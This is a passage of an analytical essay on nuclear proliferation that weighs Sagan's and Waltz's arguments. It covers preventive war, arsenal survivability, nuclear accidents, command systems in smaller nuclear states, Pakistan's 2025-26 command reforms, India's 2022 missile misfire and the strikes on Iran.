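Sagan applies these ideas to the three conditions on which optimists and pessimists agree: no preventive war during a rival's build-up, survivable forces, and no accidental or unauthorized use. Most of his evidence is American, partly because more of the American record is open. He also considers the United States a hard test for his theory because it has professional officers and firm civilian control. He reasons that if the problems occur there, they should be worse elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because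 the United States also ran one of the two largest and most complicated arsenals, and he blames accidents partly on complexity.

### Officers and preventive war

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack targets a rival that seems about to strike. Waltz thought preventive attacks on nuclear programs unlikely. He argued that before the rival has a bomb, the attacker must destroy its capacity to restart the program, attack repeatedly, or occupy the country. Once the rival has even a crude arsenal, the risk of retaliation is too great.

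Sagan argues that military officers are more inclined than civilians to think that war is inevitable in the long run, and if it is, it makes sense to fight while ahead. He says their training teaches them to define victory as beating the enemy's forces, whatever the political consequences. In his account, they like offensives because these let them choose the moment and follow their own plan. They also tend to plan one stage at a time and to regard governing a defeated country as the politicians' job.

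American documents show that senior officers pressed for preventive war for about a decade. In a top-secret report in September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called for readiness to strike before an aggressor could land the first blow. In April 1950, the year after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, Truman's officials ruled out a preventive attack in a policy paper known as NSC-68. They judged that bombing would not make Moscow surrender or stop it from dominating most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans and allied governments would find the attack repugnant. Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after Anderson told the *New York Times* that September that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" and thought he could justify it to Christ.

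The idea of preventive war survived in private. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, warned in a memorandum that the country's survival would soon depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians." The Air War College produced a plan called Project Control, under which the United States would take over Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe and ended its alliance with China. In mid-1954 President Eisenhower heard a briefing on a study for the Joint Chiefs that favored deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. That November Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome only if war came before the Soviets reached "atomic plenty."

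Eisenhower refused because he doubted that war was inevitable and could not see what the United States would do with a ruined Soviet Union. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" and described a starving, ungoverned expanse from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He also feared that such a war would leave the United States with a dictatorial government.

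The objections that Sagan reports from 1950 and 1954 are awkward for Waltz because fear of Soviet bombs falling on American cities plays little part in them. Officials worried about allies, public opinion, a long conventional war and the burden of occupation. Leaders who cared less about these things might have decided differently.

But the same records make Sagan's distinction between soldiers and civilians less clear. Eisenhower was a career soldier. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and the civilian secretary of the navy all called for preventive war during Truman's presidency. When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's military and civilian advisers alike recommended against using the bomb there. A person's current job may matter more than a military background, a question Sagan later listed as unanswered. He also says that the documents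 do not show the United States coming close to launching a preventive war.

In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs thought an attack on China's nuclear program was feasible with conventional weapons, and they recommended considering nuclear weapons as well. State Department officials expected a nuclear China to remain weak and cautious. But civilians in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations were interested enough in an attack to ask whether the Soviet Union would join in or at least stand aside. It refused, and they gave up the idea partly because they feared Soviet retaliation. In 1969 Soviet forces rehearsed bombing runs against mock Chinese nuclear sites, but the Politburo held back partly because the United States put its own nuclear forces on alert.

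Pakistan's generals have had more direct influence. In 1962 they urged President Ayub Khan, a general himself, to attack India while its army was busy fighting China, and he declined. Three years later his government attacked, hoping to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces. These cases show how Pakistani officers reasoned when they expected a military opportunity to pass. Neither country had nuclear weapons then, so the cases don't show how the officers would reason about a nuclear-armed India.

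In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) found the same preference in India, where civilians have kept strict control of the armed forces since independence. In the early 1980s senior officers recommended bombing Pakistan's nuclear plant at Kahuta, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided against it. In late 1986 the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, began an exercise called Brasstacks, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks, in an Indian state bordering Pakistan. Pakistan put its forces on alert. Sagan argues that Sundarji hoped for this reaction because it would give India an excuse to attack and destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. The usual explanation is that Pakistan mistook a clumsy exercise for an invasion.

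His evidence is an account from one of Sundarji's associates and the memoirs of Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western army. Hoon wrote that Brasstacks was a plan for war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi knew nothing of it. Both accounts appeared in 2000, thirteen years after the crisis, so Sundarji's motive remains uncertain. At a meeting in January 1987, Gandhi reportedly considered attacking first. Sundarji said that India's cities could be protected from a counterattack but could not explain how. A defense ministry adviser replied that there was too much to lose, and this view prevailed.

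A military's preference for striking first may be most dangerous in a crisis between states that already have nuclear weapons. Cimbala (2017) points out in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that an opponent may notice preparations for a strike and attack before they are complete.

### Weapons that are easier to find than their owners think

Waltz expected every nuclear state to hide and protect its weapons. Sagan replies that a state may want well-protected forces without paying for them. Shelters and mobile launchers take money that commanders would rather spend on more missiles. New ways of basing weapons often require new units, which existing units resist. Officers who plan to fire first see little need for weapons that can survive an attack. Even well-hidden forces have routines that spies can learn to recognize, and military organizations seldom change a practice until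 it has failed.

In the 1950s, America's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to fly them in a crisis to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Air force rules increased the danger by requiring each base's facilities to be close together to save on pipes and roads. When civilian analysts at RAND, a research organization, pointed out the danger, SAC officers resisted, fearing outside interference and embarrassment in Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed SAC and went to the air force's leaders.

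The navy's leaders did not want the missile submarines that later became the safest part of the American arsenal. They expected the missiles to take money from traditional ships, and many submariners thought their job was to sink ships with torpedoes. The project's supporters had to seek endorsement from a committee of civilian outsiders. The same committee helped rescue the long-range land-based missile, which air force general Curtis LeMay ranked sixth among his weapons priorities as late as 1956, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile.

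Soviet forces gave themselves away through habit. In 1962 the crews building missile sites in Cuba laid them out as they did at home, in patterns that American photo analysts knew. Missile silos inside the Soviet Union had triple fences and approach roads with unusually wide bends for long missiles. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through a cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable. According to Sagan, this allowed the US Navy to follow every Soviet missile submarine on patrol in the Pacific. The Soviets kept using the cable until an American spying for them told them about the tap.

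China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s. American intelligence had expected it to deploy intercontinental missiles by 1975, but it didn't do so until 1981. Sagan concedes that technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution caused some of the delay, but he adds that the officers in charge of the missiles kept asking for more while doing little to protect the ones they had. Effective camouflage and cave shelters came only after Mao approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975.

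China's experience supports both men. Its weapons stayed vulnerable for some sixteen years, including during the 1969 confrontation with Moscow. A state guided only by its own safety should have fixed this far sooner. But nobody attacked, which is what Waltz would expect if an attacker could never be sure of finding every missile.

Sagan's clearest example of a routine that ruined a strong force is a conventional one, the Egyptian air force in June 1967. Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel feared them. The Egyptians parked most of their aircraft wing to wing on the runways. They flew defensive patrols at dawn, when they thought an attack most likely, and ended them at 7:30 each morning. The Israelis struck at 7:45, while the aircraft were on the ground and the crews were at breakfast, and destroyed almost the whole force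 within hours.

Pakistan later repeated the Soviet mistake with roads. Its construction crews built wide bends and roundabouts, visible in satellite pictures, outside the garages at Sargodha where it kept its secret M-11 missiles. In the early 1990s North Korea copied Soviet designs for storing nuclear waste so closely that American analysts recognized its covert sites.

This shows that arsenals can be easier to find than their owners believe, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker would dare to strike. Like the American air commanders in 1962, an attacker may find most of the missiles but be unable to promise to destroy them all, and even a careless enemy may have hidden a few well. The risk that some missiles survive matters less to an attacker that already expects war and only wants to limit the damage.

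### Accidents, and why newcomers might do worse

For the third condition, Sagan draws on Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Nuclear forces on alert have both features. Backup devices can help, but they also make the system more complex.

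Sagan gives several reasons to expect new nuclear states to have more trouble than the superpowers did. In some, the army governs or dominates weak civilian leaders, so nobody can correct the biases he describes. An army busy with politics also loses military skill. Civilian rule may not be much better where leaders fear a coup, since they tend to promote officers for loyalty over competence.

Most recent nuclear programs began in secret, which limits outside criticism and often rules out full-scale tests. South African engineers judged that their untested first device did not meet the safety and reliability standards they were developing. Poor states may have to use cruder safety devices and warning systems. In countries with unstable governments, rival factions might fight around a weapons base, or officers might move warheads in a hurry.

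Distance also affects how long a state has to decide whether a warning is real. Washington and Moscow had many hours in the bomber age and about thirty minutes once long-range missiles arrived in the 1960s. That time did not fall below ten minutes until the 1970s, when missile submarines patrolled near their coasts. India and Pakistan share a border, so they had very little time from the start.

Sagan acknowledges that newcomers also have some advantages. Their arsenals are small and simple, so fewer things can interact in unexpected ways. A small force is also less able to destroy another, though it is more vulnerable itself. Several new nuclear states have kept warheads apart from missiles, which makes a hasty or unauthorized launch much harder. Sagan suggests that the United States and Russia should do the same.

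In 2001 Sagan doubted that India and Pakistan would keep their weapons in this condition as their missiles improved. SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 still list nearly all of both countries' warheads as not deployed. If those estimates are roughly right, peacetime restraint has lasted longer than he expected. But they are little evidence of what either army would do in a crisis, when the incentive to assemble and disperse weapons is strongest.

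### Waltz's replies and Trachtenberg's review

Waltz asked why new nuclear states should struggle with problems that the old ones had overcome. The superpowers' relations were at their worst when their forces were crude and presumably hard to control, yet they managed. He suspected that Western writers looked down on poorer countries. That charge fits some pessimists, but Sagan takes most of his examples of failure from the United States and the Soviet Union. Waltz responded to the worry about civil wars in nuclear states by asking whom the factions would aim the weapons at. Sagan answered that this question addresses only deliberate use, and that a firefight or sabotage at a base could set off a weapon nobody meant to use.

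Waltz attributed the superpowers' oversized arsenals to "decades of fuzzy thinking." Sagan asked why confused thinking that could make a state waste billions on unnecessary weapons could not also make it protect its weapons badly. This is probably his strongest reply, since Waltz's argument requires governments to be sensible about protecting their weapons even when they are foolish about how many to buy.

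Waltz could appeal to his broader theory of international politics, in which states need not be rational because those that do badly fail and the rest copy the successful. Sagan objected that failure here means using nuclear weapons. Firms can learn from a competitor's bankruptcy with little harm to themselves, but states would learn from a nuclear war only after enormous destruction.

Waltz and Sagan returned to the argument years later, in an exchange about President Obama's hope of abolishing nuclear weapons. In *Waltz Responds*, Waltz welcomed the fact that Americans now worried about weak new nuclear states instead of the Soviet Union and China. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan argued that weak states could be reckless because they had the bomb, and cited the Pakistani generals who thought it would shield them when they sent troops into Kargil in 1999.

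The historian Marc Trachtenberg thought both Waltz and Sagan had missed the main danger. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a 2002 review in *The National Interest*, he found most of what Sagan wrote hard to dispute but thought it conceded Waltz's central point. If proliferation is dangerous only because armies handle the weapons badly, a world of well-run arsenals would be safer than one without them.

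Trachtenberg doubted that even well-run arsenals would keep the peace. He disputed Waltz's assumption that one side starts a war and can be deterred from doing so. In 1939, he argued, Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland, and war came because neither did. With nuclear weapons on both sides, each government would know that the other was frightened and might try to exploit that fear. The advantage would go to whichever government was more willing to take risks. A government that accepted Waltz's theory would be especially tempted to take them, since it would expect its opponent to give way.

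He also reads the Cold War differently. Soviet policy hardened after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In 1962 American leaders accepted a confrontation over Cuba that they knew could lead to general war, and he thinks they would probably have invaded the island if talks had failed. He attributes the calmer years after 1963 to political understandings between the superpowers, reached just as clear American nuclear superiority was ending.

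Sagan could reply that a world in which every arsenal is well run is not achievable. Even so, Trachtenberg identified a gap in Sagan's theory, which barely addresses leaders who take a calculated risk with full control of their forces. Trachtenberg's own account also depends on what would have happened in wars that were never fought.

### What evidence would separate the theories?

Both theories fit the absence of nuclear war so far. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. It is also unfair because a prediction that deterrence will someday fail has no deadline.

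If organizational failings had created a 1 percent chance of nuclear use every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without any would still be about 46 percent. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, that chance would be only 2 percent. Decades of non-use are therefore strong evidence against a high annual risk but hardly any evidence against a low one, which could still be disastrous over a century or two.

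Knopf describes two studies that looked instead for cases in which pessimists should clearly have been right. David Karl examined the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969 and crises between India and Pakistan, while Devin Hagerty concentrated on the India–Pakistan crises of 1986–87 and 1990. None of these became a full-scale war, and both men counted this in Waltz's favor. Hagerty wrote in 1998 that no law of international relations was more ironclad than that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other, but India and Pakistan fought the Kargil war the following year.

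These tests were weak anyway, because Sagan expects deterrence to fail at some point, not in every crisis. Knopf suggests treating pessimism as an explanation of how Waltz's theory could fail in a few cases. This seems right, and it means Sagan and Waltz could both be correct about how states usually behave while disagreeing about how often the exceptions occur.

The theories make different predictions about events short of nuclear war. Waltz's theory predicts that a state with a dangerous enemy will protect its weapons promptly, whoever runs its army, while Sagan's predicts long delays that end when outsiders intervene, as happened with American submarines and Chinese camouflage. Leaders' reasons for rejecting preventive war are also evidence. Those recorded under Truman and Eisenhower mostly support Sagan, but the Indian adviser's warning in 1987 that there was too much to lose seems to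 fit Waltz better.

India and Pakistan offer another comparison, because civilians dominate nuclear policy in India while the army does in Pakistan. If Pakistan's weapons proved as safe and well protected as India's over several decades, that would count against Sagan's theory. He weakens this test somewhat by finding serious dangers in both countries, including Brasstacks, which happened under firm civilian control. If both strong and weak civilian control lead to trouble, he needs to show that weak control leads to more of it. That would require internal records on safety, alerts and war plans. Historians have such records for Washington in the 1950s, but Pakistan's army has not released its own.

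## Can new nuclear states control their weapons and avoid accidents?

A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when it gives the order, even during an enemy attack, and never to go off without an order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma because most measures that help with one aim hurt the other.

Adding checks on launch orders makes a false or unauthorized launch less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to be blocked. Suppose, hypothetically, that an order must pass several checks, and that in the confusion of war each one lets through 95 percent of genuine orders and stops 99 percent of false or unauthorized ones.

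| Checks in a row | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance that a bad order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last column assumes that the checks fail independently, which may make adding checks look more worthwhile than it is. Suppose one bad order in a thousand carries valid codes and would pass every check. With two checks, about one bad order in 900 gets through, and with three, about one in 1,000. The third check adds almost no safety but still makes a genuine order more likely to fail.

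### Locks, second keys and separate warheads

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a weapon, which will not arm without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s to its weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft with only a few American guards nearby. But the code has to reach the crew. If an enemy kills the people who hold the codes or cuts their communications, the weapons are useless. A government can give the codes to more people, but each extra holder weakens the protection. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command avoided this problem for years by setting the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, a claim the Air Force has denied.

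The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon and requires two people to act together to launch one. It adds little delay and protects well against one disturbed or disloyal officer, but it hardly protects at all against two officers who believe the same false message.

Storing warheads apart from missiles is the strongest protection, but it is also the slowest to undo. Crews may need hours or days to assemble the weapons, and the storage sites are tempting targets in the meantime. Clary (2022), in *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, points out that dispersing weapons in a crisis puts armed missiles on roads and armed aircraft on unfamiliar airfields, where accidents are more likely. Dispersal may also tempt an enemy to strike while the launchers are still at their bases.

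### Do safeguards make accidents rarer?

Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Each fault was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems, however careful the staff.

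He also distrusted the usual remedy of adding backups. A backup makes the system more complex, and it can hide a fault until a second one occurs or encourage people to take greater risks. Sagan worries that new nuclear states might take such risks by keeping large arsenals on high alert if the United States gave them better safety devices.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They spent time on American aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers, and their findings became known as high reliability theory. Leaders of these organizations put safety first and pay for spare equipment and overlapping duties. The organizations train constantly, study small errors before they grow, and let junior people stop an operation when something looks wrong. On a carrier, for example,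 the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt a landing.

Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected it to be a hard case for Perrow, since no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found a long list of close calls in the records.

On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

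In the same week, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service. They broke the safety rules by improvising a way to launch the missiles on their own. By the time investigators looked into it, the evidence had been altered.

The accident at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 fits Perrow's theory best. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the American air base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been circling over the base's early-warning radar as a safeguard, so that if contact with the radar was lost, commanders could ask the crew whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed. If the plane had hit the base and caused a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with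 both the radar and the bomber and detected a nuclear blast, which is how the start of a Soviet attack would have looked.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organizations achieve unusual safety and had never said that good management guarantees it. The close calls support both sides. Each began with an unplanned interaction, and at Volk Field someone noticed and stepped in, much as the Berkeley group would hope. The Malmstrom case is probably the most damaging to high reliability theory. That theory relies on organizations learning from their errors, and officers there made it harder for their superiors to learn.

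These cases come from a huge force on high alert, whereas a new nuclear state may have a small arsenal and keep its warheads in storage. Whether it stores them depends on how it resolves the always/never dilemma.

### How eight smaller nuclear states keep control

*The Fulcrum of Fragility* (Arceneaux and Feaver, 2022) surveys what it calls regional nuclear powers, meaning South Africa before it disarmed and every nuclear state except the United States and Russia. Arceneaux and Feaver ask when each government hands over the ability to fire its weapons. Earlier writers sorted states by whether leaders kept control of the weapons or gave it away, but Arceneaux and Feaver think this is the wrong question, since every government must eventually let someone fire.

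Under delegative control, officers can launch even in peacetime, and the government relies on their discipline. Under assertive control, leaders keep officers from being able to launch until late in a crisis, typically by keeping warheads in storage and using coded locks. Conditional control is tight in peacetime and loosens early in a crisis, when crews assemble the weapons and commanders become able to use them.

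| State | Type of control | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Delegative | Submarine crews can fire without a code from London |
| France | Delegative in the Cold War, unclear since | Forces apparently could launch without waiting for the president's code |
| China | Assertive | Warheads in separate storage, released only on orders from party leaders |
| Israel | Assertive, on thin evidence | A civilian agency held the nuclear cores in the early years |
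| South Africa (to 1991) | Assertive | Each bomb in two halves, in separate vaults |
| India | Assertive | The prime minister decides; civilian agencies long held the components |
| Pakistan | Conditional | Parts stored separately in peacetime, assembled early in a crisis |
| North Korea | Conditional, on thin evidence | A party committee holds the warheads until the ruler releases them |

Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort," which stays in a safe aboard each missile submarine, with instructions for the captain if the submarine loses contact with the British government. The navy's missiles have no coded locks because the armed forces successfully resisted them.

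Arceneaux and Feaver then asked why states choose the control systems they do. Fear of a nuclear attack explained little, although it should push a government to delegate control, since a dead leader can't give orders. China and India both faced nuclear-armed enemies and kept tight control. Fear of a conventional invasion explained more, since the three states that felt it most strongly, Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea, all chose delegative or conditional control. Plans for early nuclear use, powerful armies and domestic unrest each explain some cases but not others. Habit also seems to matter, since Britain kept its system after the Soviet Union collapsed. With eight states and at least five explanations, nobody can separate the causes with much confidence, and the secrecy around Israel and North Korea makes even the classification of states provisional.

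They conclude that each side of the wider debate was partly right. Optimists correctly expected that these states would avoid accidental and unauthorized nuclear use and that their crises would not escalate to nuclear war, while pessimists were right that several would choose arrangements that favor readiness over safety.

The British and French cases support the pessimists less than this suggests. Both countries have stable governments and professional forces, and they are under little pressure to fire early because their submarines are hidden in the Atlantic. Conditional control is more worrying because it removes safeguards just as tension rises. Arceneaux and Feaver describe three dangers. The enemy may read the assembly of weapons as preparation for an attack. Officers gain influence when politicians may be trying to calm things down. The handover also happens while everyone lacks reliable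 information.

### Pakistan's command system

In February 2000, Pakistan announced its National Command Authority, which sets nuclear policy and oversees the nuclear forces. The prime minister chairs it, but Arceneaux and Feaver write that, in practice, authority over nuclear use lies with its military-led secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which also looks after the weapons day to day.

As a precaution in peacetime, Pakistani crews keep the warheads off the missiles and probably store the fissile cores some distance from the detonators. The weapons also have a Pakistani version of the coded lock, most likely a fairly simple device that blocks part of the arming mechanism. But technical teams at the bases can probably bypass it, so an officer in the field with the team's help could fire a weapon without a code from the capital. This weakens the protection against unauthorized use,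 but it would also let the army fire its weapons if Indian tanks cut its communications, as it expects them to.

Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile is the clearest example of how hard it can be to keep central control of nuclear weapons in a war. Its range is only about 60 or 70 kilometers, so the launchers have to be near the front to be useful against an invading army. Indian forces could reach them quickly, so headquarters would have to decide early whether to let local commanders fire. Pakistani officials have said that central command keeps control of these missiles, but they have reason to say so even if it wouldn't be true in a war, and outsiders can't check.

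Foreign help with nuclear security has been limited. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons. The United States did not share its own lock technology, and Pakistani officers suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the bombs.

The top level of command in this system has changed a lot since Pakistan's fighting with India in May 2025. That November, parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution, which abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee. It also made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces, with authority over the navy and air force. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says this gives him full command over the Strategic Plans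 Division.

The reform also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, who oversees the nuclear forces and must be an army general. According to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, the prime minister can extend the commander's term by three years on the recommendation of the chief of defence forces, and no court can hear a challenge to the appointment. The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, notes that the commander reports through the army's chain of command. The prime minister appointed General Aamer Raza as the first commander in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026).

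On August 20, 2026, Pakistan's National Assembly changed the law on the National Command Authority to give the army chief the place formerly held by the joint chiefs' chairman. A companion defence law gave him operational command of all the armed forces and made him accountable to the federal government. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026* (2026) reports that an opposition member complained of not receiving copies of the bills and that the opposition walked out. According to Andreopoulos in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, the defence law went from cabinet approval to the president's signature in one day.

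It is hard to say how much this changes the danger of nuclear use. The army already dominated nuclear policy, and the old chairman was nearly always an army general. A single chain of command may prevent contradictory orders in a crisis. But the chairman was a different person from the army chief and had his own say in decisions, whereas one officer now has a role in both the conventional war and the nuclear forces. If he misjudges a battle with India, fewer people of similar rank can tell him so. The public text of the laws does not specify when commanders in the field would gain the ability to fire, so Pakistan's system is probably still conditional.

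### The missile that India fired by mistake

On March 9, 2022, an Indian air force unit launched an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* says it landed about 125 kilometers inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, but hurt no one.

The air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile launched because its "combat connectors" were still plugged in. These connectors link a live missile to a junction box on its launcher, and crews are supposed to disconnect them before moving. A convoy was taking a mobile launcher out as part of an inspection, and Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reports that the convoy's commander had not made sure the missiles were unplugged. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that the air force also said the crew knew about the connectors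 and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. NDTV describes the event as a simulation exercise.

Pakistan's air defense center detected the missile soon after launch and tracked it for about seven minutes until it hit the ground. India gave no warning. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next evening, and India acknowledged it only the day after that. The two governments had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but that agreement does not cover cruise missiles. A separate agreement, signed in 2007, covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, but this missile was not carrying one.

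Pakistan protested, summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and asked for a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one. Bloomberg News reported at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested something had gone wrong on the Indian side.

India's defense ministry at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, in a statement quoted by Firstpost. The air force's inquiry heard 16 witnesses and in August 2022 blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure. The government dismissed them. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court, arguing that he had followed the procedures and that they had gaps. Perrow argues that investigators tend to settle on operator error, which spares the people who designed the system. Even on the air force's account, the design is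 open to question, because a forgotten plug and one wrong action were enough to launch a live missile.

Kazmi, writing for a research center in Islamabad, rejects the whole account and thinks India most likely fired on purpose. The change in the official story is some reason for suspicion. But India had no obvious reason to send an unarmed missile into a wall, and a government covering up a deliberate shot would probably not risk a lawsuit by dismissing the officers who fired it.

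A statement by India's own government supports the pessimists' case. The Wire reports that the government's lawyer told the court in March 2023 that the launch "could have led to a situation of war." Pakistan had no way to know during those seven minutes what the missile carried. The failure also happened in a country with firm civilian control and, by Arceneaux and Feaver's account, one of the tighter nuclear command systems.

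An optimist can answer that the incident did not involve the nuclear safeguards. India keeps most of its nuclear warheads off their missiles, so a careless crew could fire only a conventional weapon. Pakistan's officers saw a single missile that was not heading for an important target, judged correctly that a real attack would look different, and waited. Waltz would expect people to behave this way when a mistake could lead to the destruction of their cities.

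One accident without escalation is very weak evidence, though. Even if such a launch had an even chance of leading to a counterstrike, half of them would end without one. The 2022 launch also happened when there was no crisis. In a crisis, Pakistan might already have assembled its weapons and given some to field commanders, and its officers would have been expecting an attack when the missile appeared. India's safeguards may also be weakening. Arceneaux and Feaver note that India increasingly relies on missiles kept in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached. Canisters make a force harder to destroy because it can fire sooner and move more easily. But these missiles lack the separation between warhead and launcher that limited the harm in 2022, so safety depends on the coded lock and the crew.

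## Are the first years the most dangerous, and do nuclear states learn restraint?

A rival may attack a state to stop it from completing its first nuclear arsenal. Once the state has the weapons, its own leaders may overestimate what they can gain by threatening to use them. Optimists expect both dangers to pass, because rivals lose the chance to attack and leaders learn what the weapons can't do. The nuclear learning hypothesis is that states become more cautious as they gain experience with nuclear weapons. Waltz relied on it when he argued that slow proliferation was safe.

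### Attacks before the arsenal is ready

A government that sees an enemy building a bomb faces what strategists call a closing window, because it can attack now at fairly low risk or later at enormous risk. It also has to expect tougher demands from the enemy in future. The enemy's promise of moderation offers little reassurance, because nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had nuclear weapons.

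Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, examined how the spread of nuclear weapons affected armed conflict from 1945 to 2001. The closer a state came to having nuclear weapons, the more likely others were to attack it, especially over territory. Once it had them, the risk fell sharply, though not below the risk for states that had never tried to get them. Beardsley and Asal likewise found that states with nuclear weapons programs were more prone to crises.

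Taken at face value, these results mean that trying to get the bomb puts a state in more danger, and that getting it removes most of that added danger. But some of the extra attacks would probably have happened anyway, because states with dangerous enemies are the most likely to start a program and may speed it up when war looks close.

Governments have considered attacking nuclear programs much more often than they have attacked them. None of the proposals to strike the Soviet Union, China or Pakistan led to an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated a freeze instead. All four targets could have done the attacker or its allies great harm without nuclear weapons. The Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

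Iraq and Syria were in a weaker position. Iraq was already at war with Iran when Israeli jets destroyed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, before the reactor had started up. Syria's reactor was a copy of the North Korean one at Yongbyon, built with North Korean help. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Dangerous Nuclear Future*, describe how the Syrians made the building look like an old Crusader fort and left it unguarded to avoid attracting attention. Israeli agents discovered it only by breaking into a laptop in Vienna that belonged to Syria's atomic energy chief. The laptop held photographs of the reactor core and of North Korean scientists. Israel bombed the site in September 2007, and Syria did not retaliate.

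The raids had different results. Syria had no known second route to a bomb and never rebuilt, and Islamic State fighters overran that part of the country in 2014. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The 1991 bombing missed much of that effort, which UN inspectors found and dismantled after the war. A raid therefore seems to work best against a program that depends on a single large building and foreign help, and Iran's program doesn't depend on either.

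### The attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. President Trump said they had "completely and totally obliterated" the main enrichment plants. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) describes how quickly officials began to disagree about the damage. Within three days, a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's program at a few months. The defense secretary said years, and about a week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years.

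The United States and Israel began a wider campaign in February 2026. JURIST's commentary *US-Iran War* (March 2026) calls keeping Iran non-nuclear a leading aim of both governments. A memorandum of understanding followed in June. In *After the Iran War*, Beres predicted that it would at best leave the risk of Iranian nuclear weapons unchanged.

By early November Trump was talking about another strike, this time on Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment site. American and Israeli officials believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 bombing. Croucher reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, has watched the mountain by satellite for six years and can neither confirm nor rule out the move. Another institute estimates that the complex's halls are at least 100 meters underground, while the heaviest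 American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 meters.

Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. No inspector has verified where it is now. The attacks damaged Iran's program, but outsiders know less about the program now than they did when inspectors could visit.

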